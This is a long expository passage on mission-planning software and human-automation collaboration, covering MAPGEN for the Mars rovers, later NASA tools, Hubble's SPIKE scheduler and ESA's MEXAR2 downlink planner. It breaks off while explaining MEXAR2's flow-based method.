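Bresina and Morris work through a conflict from the rover mission. A TAP was trying to add an X-ray measurement to a plan that already contained another one, followed by a measurement with the Mössbauer spectrometer, which identifies minerals containing iron. The planner had decided that the rover would switch on the Mössbauer spectrometer before it communicated with an orbiter. The original report had 49 links. In a simplified model of the rover it had 30, and merging neighbouring links with the same origin reduced it to nine. In essence the rover had too little time before the communication pass:

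| Part of the chain | Seconds |
|---|---|
| New X-ray measurement | 31,159 |
| Existing X-ray measurement | 29,440 |
| Moving the arm and switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer | 220 |
| Required gap before communication | 420 |
| Total time needed | 61,239 |
| Time from the start of the plan to the communication pass | 44,874 |

The chain takes about 17 hours, but the rover has only about 12.5. Merging links in this way typically shortened reports from the mission by a factor of about ten. A summary can leave out a detail that somebody needs, so the team also considered letting the TAP expand any part of it.

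Bresina and Morris's software explained this conflict in two parts. To make room for the new measurement, the existing X-ray measurement would have to start at least 31,159 seconds into the plan, but the rest of the plan required it to start by 14,794 seconds. The explanation gave the new activity's constraints in detail. From the rest of the plan, it included only the orderings the planner itself had added, because Bresina and Morris assumed that the TAP remembered the other constraints but had never seen those orderings.

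The software then recommended removing the Mössbauer measurement, adding the new X-ray measurement, and putting the Mössbauer measurement back. This let the planner move the Mössbauer measurement to after the communication pass, and the plan gained an observation without losing one. The existing X-ray measurement could continue through the pass because only switching on the Mössbauer spectrometer was incompatible with communication. The planner's arbitrary choice of order had blocked the new measurement, and a TAP working from the raw report would have had to find that problem among 49 links.

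Bresina and Morris built these explanations into a standalone version of MAPGEN after the landings. The software did not test its recommendations before presenting them, and one could fail because of a conflict elsewhere in the plan. Bresina and Morris had also not shown that TAPs worked better with the explanations. They wanted to study this, but the few people who could have taken part were busy running missions.

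### Working around the program

MAPGEN always kept the plan consistent because EUROPA could not propagate through a plan that contained a violation. But when people rearrange a schedule, their intermediate versions often break the rules.

Barrett and Starbird, at JPL, describe the roundabout edits that resulted. TAPs commonly wanted to start by lining up a group of activities end to end, while keeping the freedom to reorder them later. This often meant adding the activities one at a time near the right place, then shifting each to start exactly when the previous one ended. If the model did not allow the activities to overlap, the TAP could instead put them in order and drag the last one to line them all up. But many activities could not overlap with a communication pass either, so the TAP could not push the chain of activities past one. Some TAPs deleted the pass, moved the chain and put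 the pass back.

The trick was risky because communication passes were usually the only activities whose times everybody knew in advance, and forgetting to restore one would have been a major mistake. MAPGEN's timing checks could not catch this mistake, because MAPGEN kept the plan consistent even after the pass was deleted. The TAP had to remember to restore the pass, or somebody had to notice at a later review that it was missing.

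Swapping two activities often took similar steps. The TAP deleted one, moved the other into its new position and reinserted the first. Bresina and colleagues had designed the super-move for reordering, but it worked only if the planner could find a place for the activity. Barrett and Starbird report that the extra steps used up valuable time and made training longer, but they give no figures for the time lost. They also say that operators liked the constrained move very much.

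They proposed to keep that move but drop the planner behind it. Their program checks each constraint and enforces only those that the current schedule satisfies, so the enforced constraints cannot contradict one another. An operator can switch off enforcement, break a constraint, and rearrange the activities. Switching enforcement back on never moves an activity, and the program can enforce the broken constraint again once the schedule satisfies it.

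The program first computes the tightest bounds between every pair of activities, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps for *n* activities, or about a million for a hundred activities. Moving an activity then requires only one pass through its list of bounds, which seems instantaneous for a day's plan. Barrett and Starbird added commands for common edits, such as giving several activities the same start time or sliding a group until it meets the next activity. Each command follows a fixed procedure without searching, so the operator can predict what it will do.

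They recommended their commands for teams that had only hours to plan and needed to follow the plan in detail as it took shape. A team with a week to plan an orbiter's activities could instead run optimisation software and take the time to understand the result.

MAPGEN's designers agreed that users sometimes needed to work with an invalid plan. They had designed a way to disable constraints and enable them again but never had the chance to build it. The relaxed mode that Bresina and Morris describe in 2006 partly met this need by removing the expedient constraints. This let the TAP move activities more freely, but the mode still enforced the scientists' constraints.

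### From enforcement to advice

The next generation of tools gave the operator more control over where to place activities. *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which the operator can put activities almost anywhere. EUROPA 2, the successor to MAPGEN's constraint engine, checks the plan in the background, and the tool lists any violations and tries to explain them. It repairs them only when the operator selects "Fix Violations". It then marks each activity it has moved, and the operator can undo the changes.

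The new system also let operators switch off individual flight rules, because the planner's model could be flawed. For the 2004 rovers, a planning expert had written the model by hand from the mission's dictionary of activities, and the two often didn't match. Managers could also authorise an exception to a rule in the middle of the day, when nobody had time to change the model. Strictly enforcing an outdated rule can keep operators from using a safe plan.

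With this freedom, a plan in progress no longer had to satisfy the planner's constraints at every step, but people had to fix or accept any remaining violations before approving it. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that lessons from MAPGEN influenced M-SLICE, the ground system then planned for the Mars Science Laboratory mission, which landed Curiosity. For the Phoenix lander, which was due to reach Mars earlier, the team used EUROPA 2 mainly to check and repair timing constraints, without a model of the spacecraft. A separate JPL program, APCore, handled many of the other checks.

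## Why rover planners rarely accepted a whole generated plan

MAPGEN could plan an entire sol by itself, and its designers said it did this well, but TAPs rarely used the function. They preferred to add requests to the plan a few at a time, although the planner satisfied the same rules either way.

### Three planning functions

Bresina and colleagues describe three functions that gave the TAP increasing control over the plan.

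| Function | What the TAP chose | What the planner chose |
|---|---|---|
| Plan all | When to run the planner | Which requests to include, and their order and times |
| Plan selected goals | Which requests to add next | Whether they fitted, and where |
| Place selected goals | One request and its approximate time | The closest time it could find within the rules |

Bresina and colleagues report that "Plan all" produced plans with a near-optimal number of observations, but they give no counts. The measure is also narrow, as the earlier example of a rover with two free hours showed.

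The planner used priorities that the scientists had set, but it could not use preferences that nobody had encoded. Some of these preferences came from bargaining. Aghevli and colleagues, who designed MAPGEN's successor, point out that scientists negotiated over which requests to cut, and that one might give up an observation in exchange for more time with the rover on a later sol. The planner worked from a list of requests for a single sol, so it had no record of such deals.

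Bresina and colleagues hoped to encode at least the preferences about timing. They extended the Constraint Editor so that a scientist could, for example, ask for a reading as near noon as possible. The planner then needed a rule for combining everyone's preferences. Suppose three scientists rate the timing of their observations out of 10. Plan A gets 9, 9 and 3, while plan B gets 6, 6 and 6. A utilitarian rule adds the ratings and selects plan A, 21 to 18. A weakest-link rule compares the lowest ratings and selects plan B, 6 to 3. A Pareto rule ranks one plan above another only if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so it selects neither. Efficient methods existed for applying each rule, under certain assumptions about the preferences. But choosing a rule meant deciding how to share the rover among the scientists, and someone would have had to justify that decision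 too.

### Explaining the plan to the meeting

In early user tests, operators found that plans the program built all at once were too hard to analyse in the time they had. These plans also tended to lack an intuitive structure, so the TAP could not explain them at the approval meeting.

A generated plan might scatter a geologist's four pictures of one outcrop across the day, between other people's observations. The plan is valid if no constraint requires the pictures to be close together. If the geologist asks why they are so far apart, the TAP can only answer that the search happened to put them there. Even if the geologist doesn't object, nobody at the meeting can tell whether the arrangement serves a purpose or whether moving one picture would disrupt something else.

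With "plan selected goals", the TAP added a few requests, checked where the planner had put them, adjusted them and then added more. The TAP therefore did much of the review while building the plan, when a bad placement was still easy to change. The scientists at the meeting had not followed every step, so they still depended on the TAP to explain the plan.

Users also wanted to tell the planner to leave part of the plan alone, such as a block of time or a set of activities. MAPGEN was designed to keep its changes small, but it had no setting for this. A TAP who had checked the morning's activities therefore had to check them again if the planner rearranged them to fit in an afternoon request.

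### The cost of building in pieces

Building a plan in pieces took more of the TAP's attention than generating the whole plan at once, but it may not have taken more time overall, because the TAP would have had to study a generated plan before defending it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison. Working in pieces also helped near a deadline, since the TAP had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

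It could also lead to lost observations, as when an arbitrary ordering blocked the X-ray measurement described earlier. Bresina and colleagues report that using "plan selected goals" repeatedly produced a result similar to that of "plan all", so the loss was probably small on most sols.

After five years, the rover team had made its plans easier to review by deciding most of their structure before opening MAPGEN. Barrett and colleagues describe how the team fitted science activities into the windows of the skeleton plan, usually one after another. The TAP then shortened or deleted activities until the energy forecast was acceptable, and slid others earlier to fill the gaps. Small changes were easy. Moving an observation from one sol to another was possible but difficult, because it broke the constraints that held this structure together, and people rarely requested it. The team could check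 a familiar kind of plan quickly, partly because it had stopped considering many of the alternatives.

### Understanding and the feeling of control

The TAPs' preference for building a plan in pieces doesn't prove that they understood the finished plan better. Someone who has placed every request may feel in control of a plan without knowing why it turned out the way it did.

The approval meeting is some evidence that TAPs had real understanding, because they had to answer questions from people who knew the instruments and the rover. Just feeling in control would not have helped them much there. But there is no published record of how often their answers were right.

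Building a plan in pieces did not fix all of the tool's known shortcomings. TAPs still could not see the orderings the planner had added, and they did not use its long conflict reports. Bresina and colleagues also list questions that the system should have been able to answer, such as what would have to go if the rover were to drive further, or which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. Building in pieces probably helped TAPs know what was in the plan and why each request was there much more than it helped them know what it would take to fit in something else.

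People can be free to change a plan without understanding its constraints. *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning* (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023) describes a case from the International Space Station involving Playbook, a program that lets astronauts schedule their own activities. One crew member was free to move activities but could not resolve a complicated series of conflicts in a day's plan. She said that not understanding the reasons for the constraints had contributed to the failure. The developers then changed Playbook to describe each constraint in simple language and shade the times when an activity would break one. Crews in simulated missions on Earth later used the improved versions to produce plans without violations, after minimal training.

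Zheng and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to the user helps maintain a "positive sense of control". They were still testing whether the new features improved performance, measuring the time people took, the violations they created, and their ratings of trust and workload. A similar test of MAPGEN could have asked TAPs to find a planted fault in a plan they had built in pieces and another in a plan the program had generated whole. No such test seems to have been published, so the argument that TAPs understood their own plans better rests on the early user tests and on what TAPs told the developers.

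### The estimate of 20 to 40 percent more science

MAPGEN's developers spent three years and $3.25 million on the program. In an account carried by SpaceNews, project leader Kanna Rajan and his team said mission personnel credited MAPGEN with a 20 to 40 percent increase in science over the manual approach used on Pathfinder, which carried the Sojourner rover to Mars. The figures were subjective estimates by scientists and managers.

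These people knew the work well, so their impression that MAPGEN helped deserves some weight, but the percentage is hard to interpret. The estimate does not define a unit of science, which could mean the number of observations, the amount of data or the value of the results. The baseline was also a different mission, with a smaller rover, other instruments and another team. Some of the difference may have come from the Constraint Editor, the larger staff or the rovers.

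The estimate also cannot show that automatic planning caused the gain. TAPs relied heavily on other functions, such as the constrained move, and hardly at all on "plan all", so the figure is little evidence of what a fully automatic planner would have achieved.

The mission could have compared the tools more fairly by having two groups plan some past sols again from the original requests, one with MAPGEN and one with the older editor alone, and having scientists judge the plans without knowing which tool each group had used. The mission had produced nearly two thousand plans by 2006, and archived plans could be reused, as Aghevli and colleagues did when they reran some to test a new model of the rover.

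The mission also reported that MAPGEN made it easier to explore "what if" questions and to replan late in the shift. Both gains are plausible, because the TAP could try a request, see at once what moved, and change the plan again. Rajan likewise stressed that the TAP could revise a plan many times to preserve what the scientists wanted from it. But the TAP had to test each alternative by hand, since the program could not suggest what to give up. MAPGEN was also one of a chain of separate tools, and the translations that passed the plan from one to the next mostly worked in one direction, so a late change that needed an earlier tool was not easy to make.

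### Successor tools for Phoenix and Curiosity

In *The design of efficient ground software tools*, McCurdy, Pyrzak and Vera (2006) argue that MAPGEN's underlying technology was solid but that too little attention to its users had held it back. Their remedy was SPIFe, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration, based on hundreds of hours of observing and working in rover operations. SPIFe was part of Ensemble, a platform on which several NASA teams built their tools. These tools shared one copy of the plan, so people could use them in any order.

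SPIFe kept the automated planner but reduced its role. Marquez, Ludowise and colleagues describe SPIFe in *Evolving from Planning and Scheduling to Real-Time Operations Support* as "not a highly automated planning system". They explain that experience on Mars had shown how much the usefulness of planning software depended on the way people worked with it.

The Phoenix lander mission at first left out the EUROPA 2 constraint engine because money and time were short, managers saw automated planning as a risk, and APCore already did some of the same checks. The mission added it later because the engine's developers had meanwhile built a version for Curiosity that other programs could use for simple services, such as finding a timing conflict. Adding it then cost little, and the mission could easily have removed it. According to *Ensemble planning tool used by Phoenix science team*, after the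 2008 landing the person assembling the science plan could add an observation at the robotic arm team's request, position it and check its resource use within seconds.

The developers expected Curiosity to need automatic planning most, because it had more instruments and more complex ones. Their 2006 prototype for the mission used EUROPA 2 to repair broken flight rules and to work out when the rover should be awake. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the finished tool, MSLICE, includes a Plan Advisor, which the developers added in response to feedback from the earlier rovers. Staff still use MSLICE's constraint features, but only occasionally, to convey their intent and to influence some of the command sequences.

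### COCPIT and Copilot for Perseverance

Perseverance's planners had a stronger reason to automate because the 2018 plan for the mission called for a single five-hour shift per planning cycle from landing, while earlier rover missions had started with two shifts. The mission built COCPIT, a web-based planning tool developed from Playbook. Deliz, Connell and colleagues explain in *COCPIT* that scientists and engineers on different continents can edit the same plan at once and see one another's changes. On earlier missions, they had often shared a screen and asked someone else to make the change. When they have finished, an authorised user can lock the plan to prevent changes after the final review.

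COCPIT divides the work more clearly than MAPGEN did. People decide what the rover should do, and a separate program called Copilot schedules it. At the start of the mission, people also fixed the exact time of each main block of activities. Copilot checked those times and added the periods when the rover's computer had to be awake and its instruments had to warm up. This was a sensible place to begin, because scientists are unlikely to care exactly when a heater comes on and the calculation is laborious. The length of a warm-up depends on the season and the time of day, and the battery gains charge only while the rover sleeps.

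Copilot's method is simpler than MAPGEN's. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) describes how Copilot takes activities in order of priority, looks for a valid time for each and never revises a choice. It can therefore miss a schedule that a longer search would find, but people can follow its steps. A companion tool, Crosscheck, displays those steps and explains why an activity failed to fit. If no time satisfies all the basic constraints, Crosscheck identifies the smallest groups of constraints that conflict. In one example, no time satisfied both the activity's permitted hours and its dependency on another activity. An operator can act on an explanation like that much more easily than on a MAPGEN report with hundreds of constraints.

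The mission gave Copilot more freedom gradually by letting people set a range of times for an activity instead of an exact time. When the team prepared to move scheduling onto the rover, the developers at first added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) considered the extra work worthwhile because it built trust and let the team test the system in stages. They found that winning agreement and trust was often harder than writing the software.

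Operators also had to learn how the scheduler chooses start times. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that nine times out of ten an activity starts as early as people have allowed, even if that wastes energy. The scheduler does not look for a time that would save heating or let the rover sleep longer, although an experienced planner might expect it to. The mission taught operators to expect early starts and looked for ways to help them save energy by adjusting the permitted times before the plan left Earth. An operator who knows how the scheduler behaves can predict most of a schedule before seeing it, which was never possible with MAPGEN's "plan all".

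Onboard scheduling became the mission's main mode in October 2023. The rover uses many of the same algorithms as Copilot, but people can no longer inspect the final schedule before it takes effect. They review the activities and the limits on when each may run.

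## Two-stage scheduling and human review for the Hubble Space Telescope

The Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in April 1990, needs a plan that covers a year or more and serves hundreds of astronomers with separate projects, whereas a rover team planned one to three sols at a time for a single group of scientists. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore makes Hubble's plan in two stages. Its software and staff first assign most observations to periods of up to several weeks, and later set the exact order of observations one week at a time. The institute adopted these longer periods because its first long-range plans, which assigned each observation to a single week, repeatedly failed.

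### The scheduling problem

Johnston reports in *Spike*, an account of Hubble's first 18 months in orbit, that the staff had to schedule 10,000 to 30,000 observations a year. The telescope circles the Earth about every 96 minutes, and the Earth can block its view of a target for up to 40 minutes of each orbit. Hubble must not point too close to the Sun, the Moon or the bright edge of the Earth. It needs guide stars to hold its aim, and power and temperature limits restrict how far it can roll. Observing also stops near the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the Earth's radiation belts reach unusually low altitudes.

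Astronomers add conditions of their own. One may need images of a variable star at fixed intervals, and another may need the telescope to be in a particular orientation or in the darkness of the Earth's shadow. Some of these conditions link exposures that are months apart. The staff had to schedule nearly everything in advance, because astronomers could do little in real time beyond small corrections to the pointing.

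The institute divided the work among several programs. Transformation grouped exposures into scheduling units of about five exposures each. SPIKE, which the institute began developing in 1987, assigned these units to weeks in a schedule covering a year or more. Another program then ordered each week's observations and generated the command sequence. According to *Minimizing Conflicts* (Minton, Johnston and colleagues, 1992), an initial scheduling system built with conventional methods would have needed more than three weeks to schedule one week of observations.

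### Suitability functions

SPIKE represents each constraint as a suitability function, which scores every possible start time for an observation. A score of 0 means the time is forbidden, 1 means it is normal, and scores in between mark times that are allowed but less desirable. Miller and Johnston, who worked on SPIKE, give the example of a spacecraft roll of up to 30 degrees, which is sometimes allowable but best avoided.

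SPIKE multiplies the scores from all the constraints. Here is an example covering four weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roll angle | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Combined suitability | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Week 2 is the best choice. Week 3 is impossible despite its ideal roll angle, because another factor is zero, which makes the product zero. Multiplication can therefore handle both hard constraints and preferences, which MAPGEN's network could not do.

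People still had to choose the scores. Three minor drawbacks scored at 0.8 each multiplied to 0.51, so SPIKE treated them as roughly equal to one serious drawback scored at 0.5, though an astronomer might not have agreed. SPIKE's display showed the score for each constraint beneath the combined score, so the staff could see which condition had made a week unattractive.

Some scores depend on the timing of other observations. If observation B must follow observation A by at least 90 days, placing A in a particular week reduces B's suitability to zero for roughly the next 13 weeks. SPIKE propagates such effects much as MAPGEN did, but over weeks instead of minutes. It also works out constraints nobody entered. If A must come before B and B before C, it records that A must come before C, which helps it count conflicts in a draft schedule accurately.

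### From a neural network to a repair rule

The simplest of SPIKE's search methods found the observation with the highest score, put it in its best week and moved on to the next, without revising earlier choices. This was fast, but Miller and Johnston warned that it could leave many observations with no suitable week.

The developers then built a neural network, arranged as a grid with a row for each scheduling unit and a column for each week. An active cell assigned its unit to that week and made incompatible cells less likely to switch on. An extra "guard" cell in each row pushed the network to place any unit still unassigned. The network needed no training because its connections came directly from the suitability functions. Sponsler, in *Genetic Algorithms Applied to the Scheduling of The Hubble Space Telescope*, tried evolving schedules instead, but found this slower than the network.

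Minton, Johnston and colleagues wanted to know why the network worked so well, and concluded that its neural design had little to do with it. At each step the network changed the cell that was most at odds with its constraints, which tended to reduce the number of conflicts. They turned this into a short procedure:

1. Start with a complete schedule, even if it contains conflicts.
2. Pick an observation that is in conflict.
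3. Move it to the week where it conflicts with the fewest others.
4. Repeat until no conflicts remain or the program reaches a limit.

If an observation clashes with two others in week 5, one in week 6 and none in week 9, it moves to week 9. Minton and colleagues tested the rule on a standard puzzle, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The rule needed about 50 moves on average, whether there were a hundred queens or a million. It did as well as the network on Hubble's schedules and ran about ten times faster, though some of the speedup came from a change of programming language. In tests before the network and the repair method entered regular use, SPIKE could schedule 1,000 units, or about 5,000 exposures, in less than an hour.

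The rule works less well when a few constraints matter far more than the rest. In *A Heuristic Repair Method for Constraint-Satisfaction and Scheduling Problems*, Minton, Johnston and colleagues give the example of a student's four-year timetable whose only error is a first-year course that the university isn't offering that year. If later courses depend on it, correcting the error may mean rebuilding much of the timetable, which is hard to tell from the number of conflicts.

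The institute deliberately planned about 30% more observing than Hubble had time for, so repair could not remove every conflict. After a set amount of effort, SPIKE removed observations until the rest fitted, choosing those with low priority, many conflicts or poor times. Johnston acknowledged that this step had received little study, although it determined whose observations were left out. Some of those astronomers had been warned, because the institute guaranteed time, barring technical problems, only to high-priority proposals. These filled about 70% of the schedule, and the institute filled the rest from a pool of supplementary proposals.

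SPIKE's users could lock any observation in place so that later searches would not move it, a control that MAPGEN's users asked for but did not have. SPIKE's users could also force an observation into the schedule and see which constraints it broke and which other observations were involved.

### Lessons from the first years in orbit

At first the staff did most of the scheduling by hand, displaying each proposal in SPIKE and picking times with high suitability. The software immediately helped find astronomers' mistakes. The program that received proposals could check only their form, while Transformation and SPIKE calculated how long the instruments needed and when the target would be visible. These calculations exposed proposals whose requirements contradicted each other.

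Soon after launch, engineers found that Hubble's main mirror had the wrong shape, and astronomers had to revise plans they had made years earlier. The institute had expected about 10% of proposals to change, but the figure was closer to 100%, partly because nearly every instrument also behaved unexpectedly in some way. A changed proposal went back to the start of the process, and the work already done on it could be wasted. After 18 months the staff had used SPIKE only once to produce a true long-term schedule. They mostly used it to find observations that could run about two months later.

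Assigning each observation to a single week made the plan more fragile, because an observation that could not run left a gap. The staff therefore began assigning more observations to each week than would fit. Miller and Johnston had expected an excess of about 20% to be enough, but it took about 100%, according to Miller in *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope*. As a result, about half of the observations had to move, and nobody could reliably tell an astronomer when an observation would happen.

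### Ranking displaced observations

The institute's developers had expected to move some observations. Shortly before launch, Sponsler and Johnston, in *An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity*, proposed a way to decide which displaced observation to reschedule first. They calculated its priority by multiplying four scores:

- the share of its linked group of observations already on the schedule
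- the share of its whole proposal already on the schedule
- 1 for a high-priority proposal, or 0 for a supplementary one
- 1 divided by the number of times the weekly scheduler had rejected it, falling to 0 at three rejections

Suppose two of the three observations in a linked group are scheduled, as are eight of the ten in their proposal. The proposal has high priority, and the weekly scheduler has rejected the group's remaining observation twice. That observation's priority is 2/3 × 8/10 × 1 × 1/2, or about 0.27. An observation that has been rejected once, with half its group and half its proposal scheduled, scores 0.25, so it has to wait.

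The formula favours experiments that are nearly complete, which makes sense because an astronomer may be unable to use half a set of linked measurements. But each further rejection lowers an observation's priority, even when the rejection was bad luck. Taken literally, the formula also gives zero to any observation with no links to others, because no part of its "group" is on the schedule. A working version would have needed an exception for this case.

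Sponsler and Johnston also measured how much each possible new time would disrupt the existing schedule. The disruption was 1 if any observation was dropped from the schedule. Otherwise it was the share of observations that moved, so moving 3 out of 30 counted as 0.1. In 50 trials on one test problem, the neural network caused an average disruption of 0.139, while an exhaustive search of every possible week averaged 0.038. They considered the improvement marginal for so much extra computing. Astronomers whose plans depended on the old dates might have valued it more.

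### Plan windows

Even with a good method, moving proposals one at a time takes a lot of work when most of them are changing. In November 1993 the institute began rebuilding its long-range planning, as Bullock, Martinez and Kinzel explain in *Observing with HST V*. Instead of assigning an observation to a single week, the institute gave it a plan window, a range of dates in which it would try to make the observation. Most windows lasted eight weeks, but an observation with tight constraints might have a shorter window, or several small ones within an eight-week period.

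Because the windows overlap, the weekly scheduler has many observations to choose from, even though the plan as a whole is not overfull. If the telescope made 30 observations a week and each had an eight-week window, about 240 windows would include any given week. Some of those observations would already have been made, but many would remain. An observation that did not fit could wait a week or two without changing the long-range plan.

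SPIKE updated the plan every night to take in the day's changes. According to Giuliano, who described the system for the institute, it took the previous plan as one of its inputs, normally left existing windows alone, and searched for new ones only for observations that had none. If a constraint changed slightly, SPIKE trimmed the window to the dates that were still possible. If little of the window remained usable, it either found a new one or flagged the observation for the staff. When a faulty proposal caused an error, SPIKE kept the old window and marked the problem for investigation, so one bad entry could not stop the whole run. Leaving existing windows alone served a similar purpose to MAPGEN's minimal perturbation, which kept a plan recognisable to the person working on it.

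Giuliano argues against scheduling the whole year in detail to find the most efficient result, because changing one observation would have meant rescheduling the entire year. The schedule would also have been optimal only for information that was soon out of date, since astronomers kept revising their proposals and nobody could predict Hubble's exact position in its orbit more than a few months ahead.

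Astronomers had reason to prefer a stable plan, since they needed to coordinate Hubble with other observations and set aside time to analyse the data. Moving an observation from April to June might improve Hubble's schedule slightly but cause an astronomer to miss a simultaneous observation from the ground.

A stable plan also kept earlier checks useful. A window in March has different guide stars and permitted roll angles from one in October, so a check made for one is of little use for the other. If SPIKE had reassigned every window each night, the staff could never have finished reviewing the plan. Bullock and colleagues add that stability gave the staff a baseline for judging progress and the effects of a fault on the spacecraft.

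Miller reports that in initial studies more than 95% of observations took place within their plan windows, even when the windows were only four weeks long. The institute did these studies around the time it introduced the method, and he gives no further details of them. The target was also easier to meet than under the old plan, because an observation had four weeks to run instead of one. Still, the result was a clear improvement, since about half the observations assigned to a week under the old plan could not run in that week. Later accounts describe the plan as stable but give no percentage.

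This stability does not seem to have reduced observing time much. Before launch, experts had expected Hubble to reach an efficiency of 35% at most, but by 2000 it was consistently above 50%, according to Workman, Kinzel and colleagues (2000), in *Impact of observing constraints and unplanned events on observatory efficiency*. They credit years of experience and analysis across the whole operation, so plan windows can account for only part of the gain. The old system, which overfilled each week, had also produced efficient schedules, but nobody could predict which observations would be in them.

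### What people decide at each stage

Staff review each Hubble observing programme long before anyone builds a weekly schedule. After a committee and the institute's director select a proposal, the astronomer submits its full details. A program coordinator helps make sure it can be scheduled, and difficult programmes also get a contact scientist who knows the instrument. The staff then carry out a technical review.

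In the 1990s, if there was no suitable time for an observation, SPIKE could help the staff see why, and they might ask the astronomer to relax a constraint. The institute later gave astronomers much the same tools as its own staff, so that before submitting a programme they could see how a constraint affected its chances of being scheduled.

| Stage | What people decide | What software does |
|---|---|---|
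| Observing programme | Astronomers set the constraints, and institute staff help correct them | Finds errors and shows when each observation could run |
| Long-range plan | Staff resolve competing demands and ask the Hubble Mission Office about priorities | Proposes plan windows and preserves existing ones |
| Weekly schedule | Schedulers choose the mix and order of observations | Helps arrange the week and produces the command sequence |
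| Before transmission | Staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center oversee a final check | Holds the verified commands for transmission |

Astronomers have a lot of influence over the constraints on their observations but little over the date. The institute moves a programme forward only for a compelling scientific reason, because this displaces other observations and usually makes the whole schedule less efficient. Astronomers normally can't add constraints after acceptance. They have good reason to check their work early, because the institute does not repeat an observation that failed through their own error, such as wrong target coordinates.

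The long-range planning staff look at all the programmes together. Adler, in *Science Planning and Scheduling in the Multi-Mission Era*, describes a plan of 2,000 to 2,500 visits over about 18 months, which the staff adjust daily. Each visit usually lasts one to five orbits. In 2009 the staff changed the planning process to make better use of observations that could run during passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly. This added three or four orbits of science a week, or up to 300 hours a year.

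The weekly schedulers, whom Adler calls "calendar builders", then choose from the observations with open windows. According to STScI's *How Is HST Scheduled?*, the resulting commands go to Goddard about five days before the week begins. Goddard had operators on duty around the clock to transmit them and watch the telescope until June 2011, when it automated this routine work and moved to office hours. Burley, Gouler and colleagues report in *Automation of Hubble Space Telescope Mission Operations* that operators first spent eight months watching the automated system, ready to take over if it failed. STScI staff continued to build each week's schedule.

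### Hubble and Webb today

The institute still plans in two stages for both Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope. Reid (2025) reports in *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb* that building a long-range plan for around 10,000 observations takes at least ten weeks from the day astronomers learn they were selected. Work on Hubble's weekly schedule now starts ten days before the first observation, down from three weeks. Webb's weekly schedule takes a week to prepare.

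The staff planning Webb's fourth year of observations aimed to fill about 80% of each day and keep the rest for requests that arrived during the year. Early Hubble plans instead put twice as many observations into a week as it could hold. Webb's plan still ran about six months past the end of the year because many astronomers wanted the same parts of the sky. When schedulers build a week, they favour observations whose windows are about to close, especially those left over from earlier years. Under Sponsler and Johnston's formula, an observation that kept missing its turn would have lost priority.

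Hubble has become harder to schedule with age. Since 2024 it has worked with fewer gyroscopes, the devices that sense its rotation, and can reach only about half the sky at any one time. According to STScI's *HST Proposal Implementation and Execution*, written for astronomers applying in 2026, the institute now spreads observations over 24 months instead of 12, and a programme with only one opportunity a year may not get a second attempt unless the astronomer relaxes its constraints.

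A few percent of observations fail once they reach the telescope, often because Hubble can't lock on to a guide star. Hubble then waits for the next observation in its fixed timetable. Webb can move on to the next available target, but it may sit idle if that observation has to happen at a set time, such as when a planet crosses in front of its star. Observations of planets around other stars take up about 30% of Webb's time, and most depend on exact timing, so the schedulers often have to revise a week's schedule after it has begun.

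Sudden events disrupt the plan even more. Hubble began observing AT2025ulz, a possible collision of neutron stars, less than 24 hours after astronomers requested it. The astronomers had prepared a nearly complete programme in advance, and a suitable communication slot was available. For urgent requests like this, schedulers and instrument teams often work around the clock to rebuild the week's schedule while protecting other observations that can't wait. The institute therefore limits how many such requests it accepts.

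## Data-downlink planning for Mars Express and how operators came to rely on it

On Mars Express, which has orbited Mars since December 2003, the European Space Agency (ESA) used a program called MEXAR2 to decide when the spacecraft should send each instrument's stored data to Earth. This task was narrower than that of rover and Hubble staff, who had to judge which observations were worth making. A good plan sends the data before newer data overwrite them, and a program can calculate whether a plan does that. Operators at ESA's control centre in Darmstadt, Germany, came to use whole plans from MEXAR2, which the TAPs rarely did with MAPGEN.

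### Memory stores and radio windows

Mars Express's antenna and instruments are fixed, so the spacecraft can point at Mars to observe or at Earth to transmit, but not both at once. It stores most of its data and sends them later in what the team calls a dump. Its memory is divided into separate packet stores, according to Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues in *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning*, a joint account by the mission's operators and MEXAR2's developers. Each instrument has one store for its science data, except the main camera, which has two. The science stores range from 300 Mbit to 4 Gbit and hold about two days of typical data. When a store is full, new data replace the oldest.

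Data on the spacecraft's own condition go into other stores, which lose the newest data when they fill up. The spacecraft switches between two sets of these stores at midnight, and the team downlinks the previous day's set as early as possible so engineers can check that the spacecraft is healthy. Only one store can transmit at a time.

The team had about four ground station passes a day. Maintenance, eclipses and observations cut these passes into windows of less than half an hour to several hours. The data rate varied from 28 to 182 kilobits per second, depending on the distance to Earth and the size of the ground antenna. The camera could produce files of nearly 1 Gbit, which would take about an hour and a half to send at the highest rate and ten hours at the lowest.

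Suppose a 300 Mbit store holds 250 Mbit when a window opens, and its instrument will add 100 Mbit before the next window. That would total 350 Mbit, so the spacecraft must send at least 50 Mbit in the first window to avoid overwriting data it has not yet sent to Earth.

### Downlink as a flow problem

MEXAR2 first decides how much each store should send in each window, then turns those amounts into timed commands. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues report in *MEXAR2* (2006) that the first step is the difficult one. For science data, the program treats this step as a maximum-flow problem, a standard mathematical problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities.

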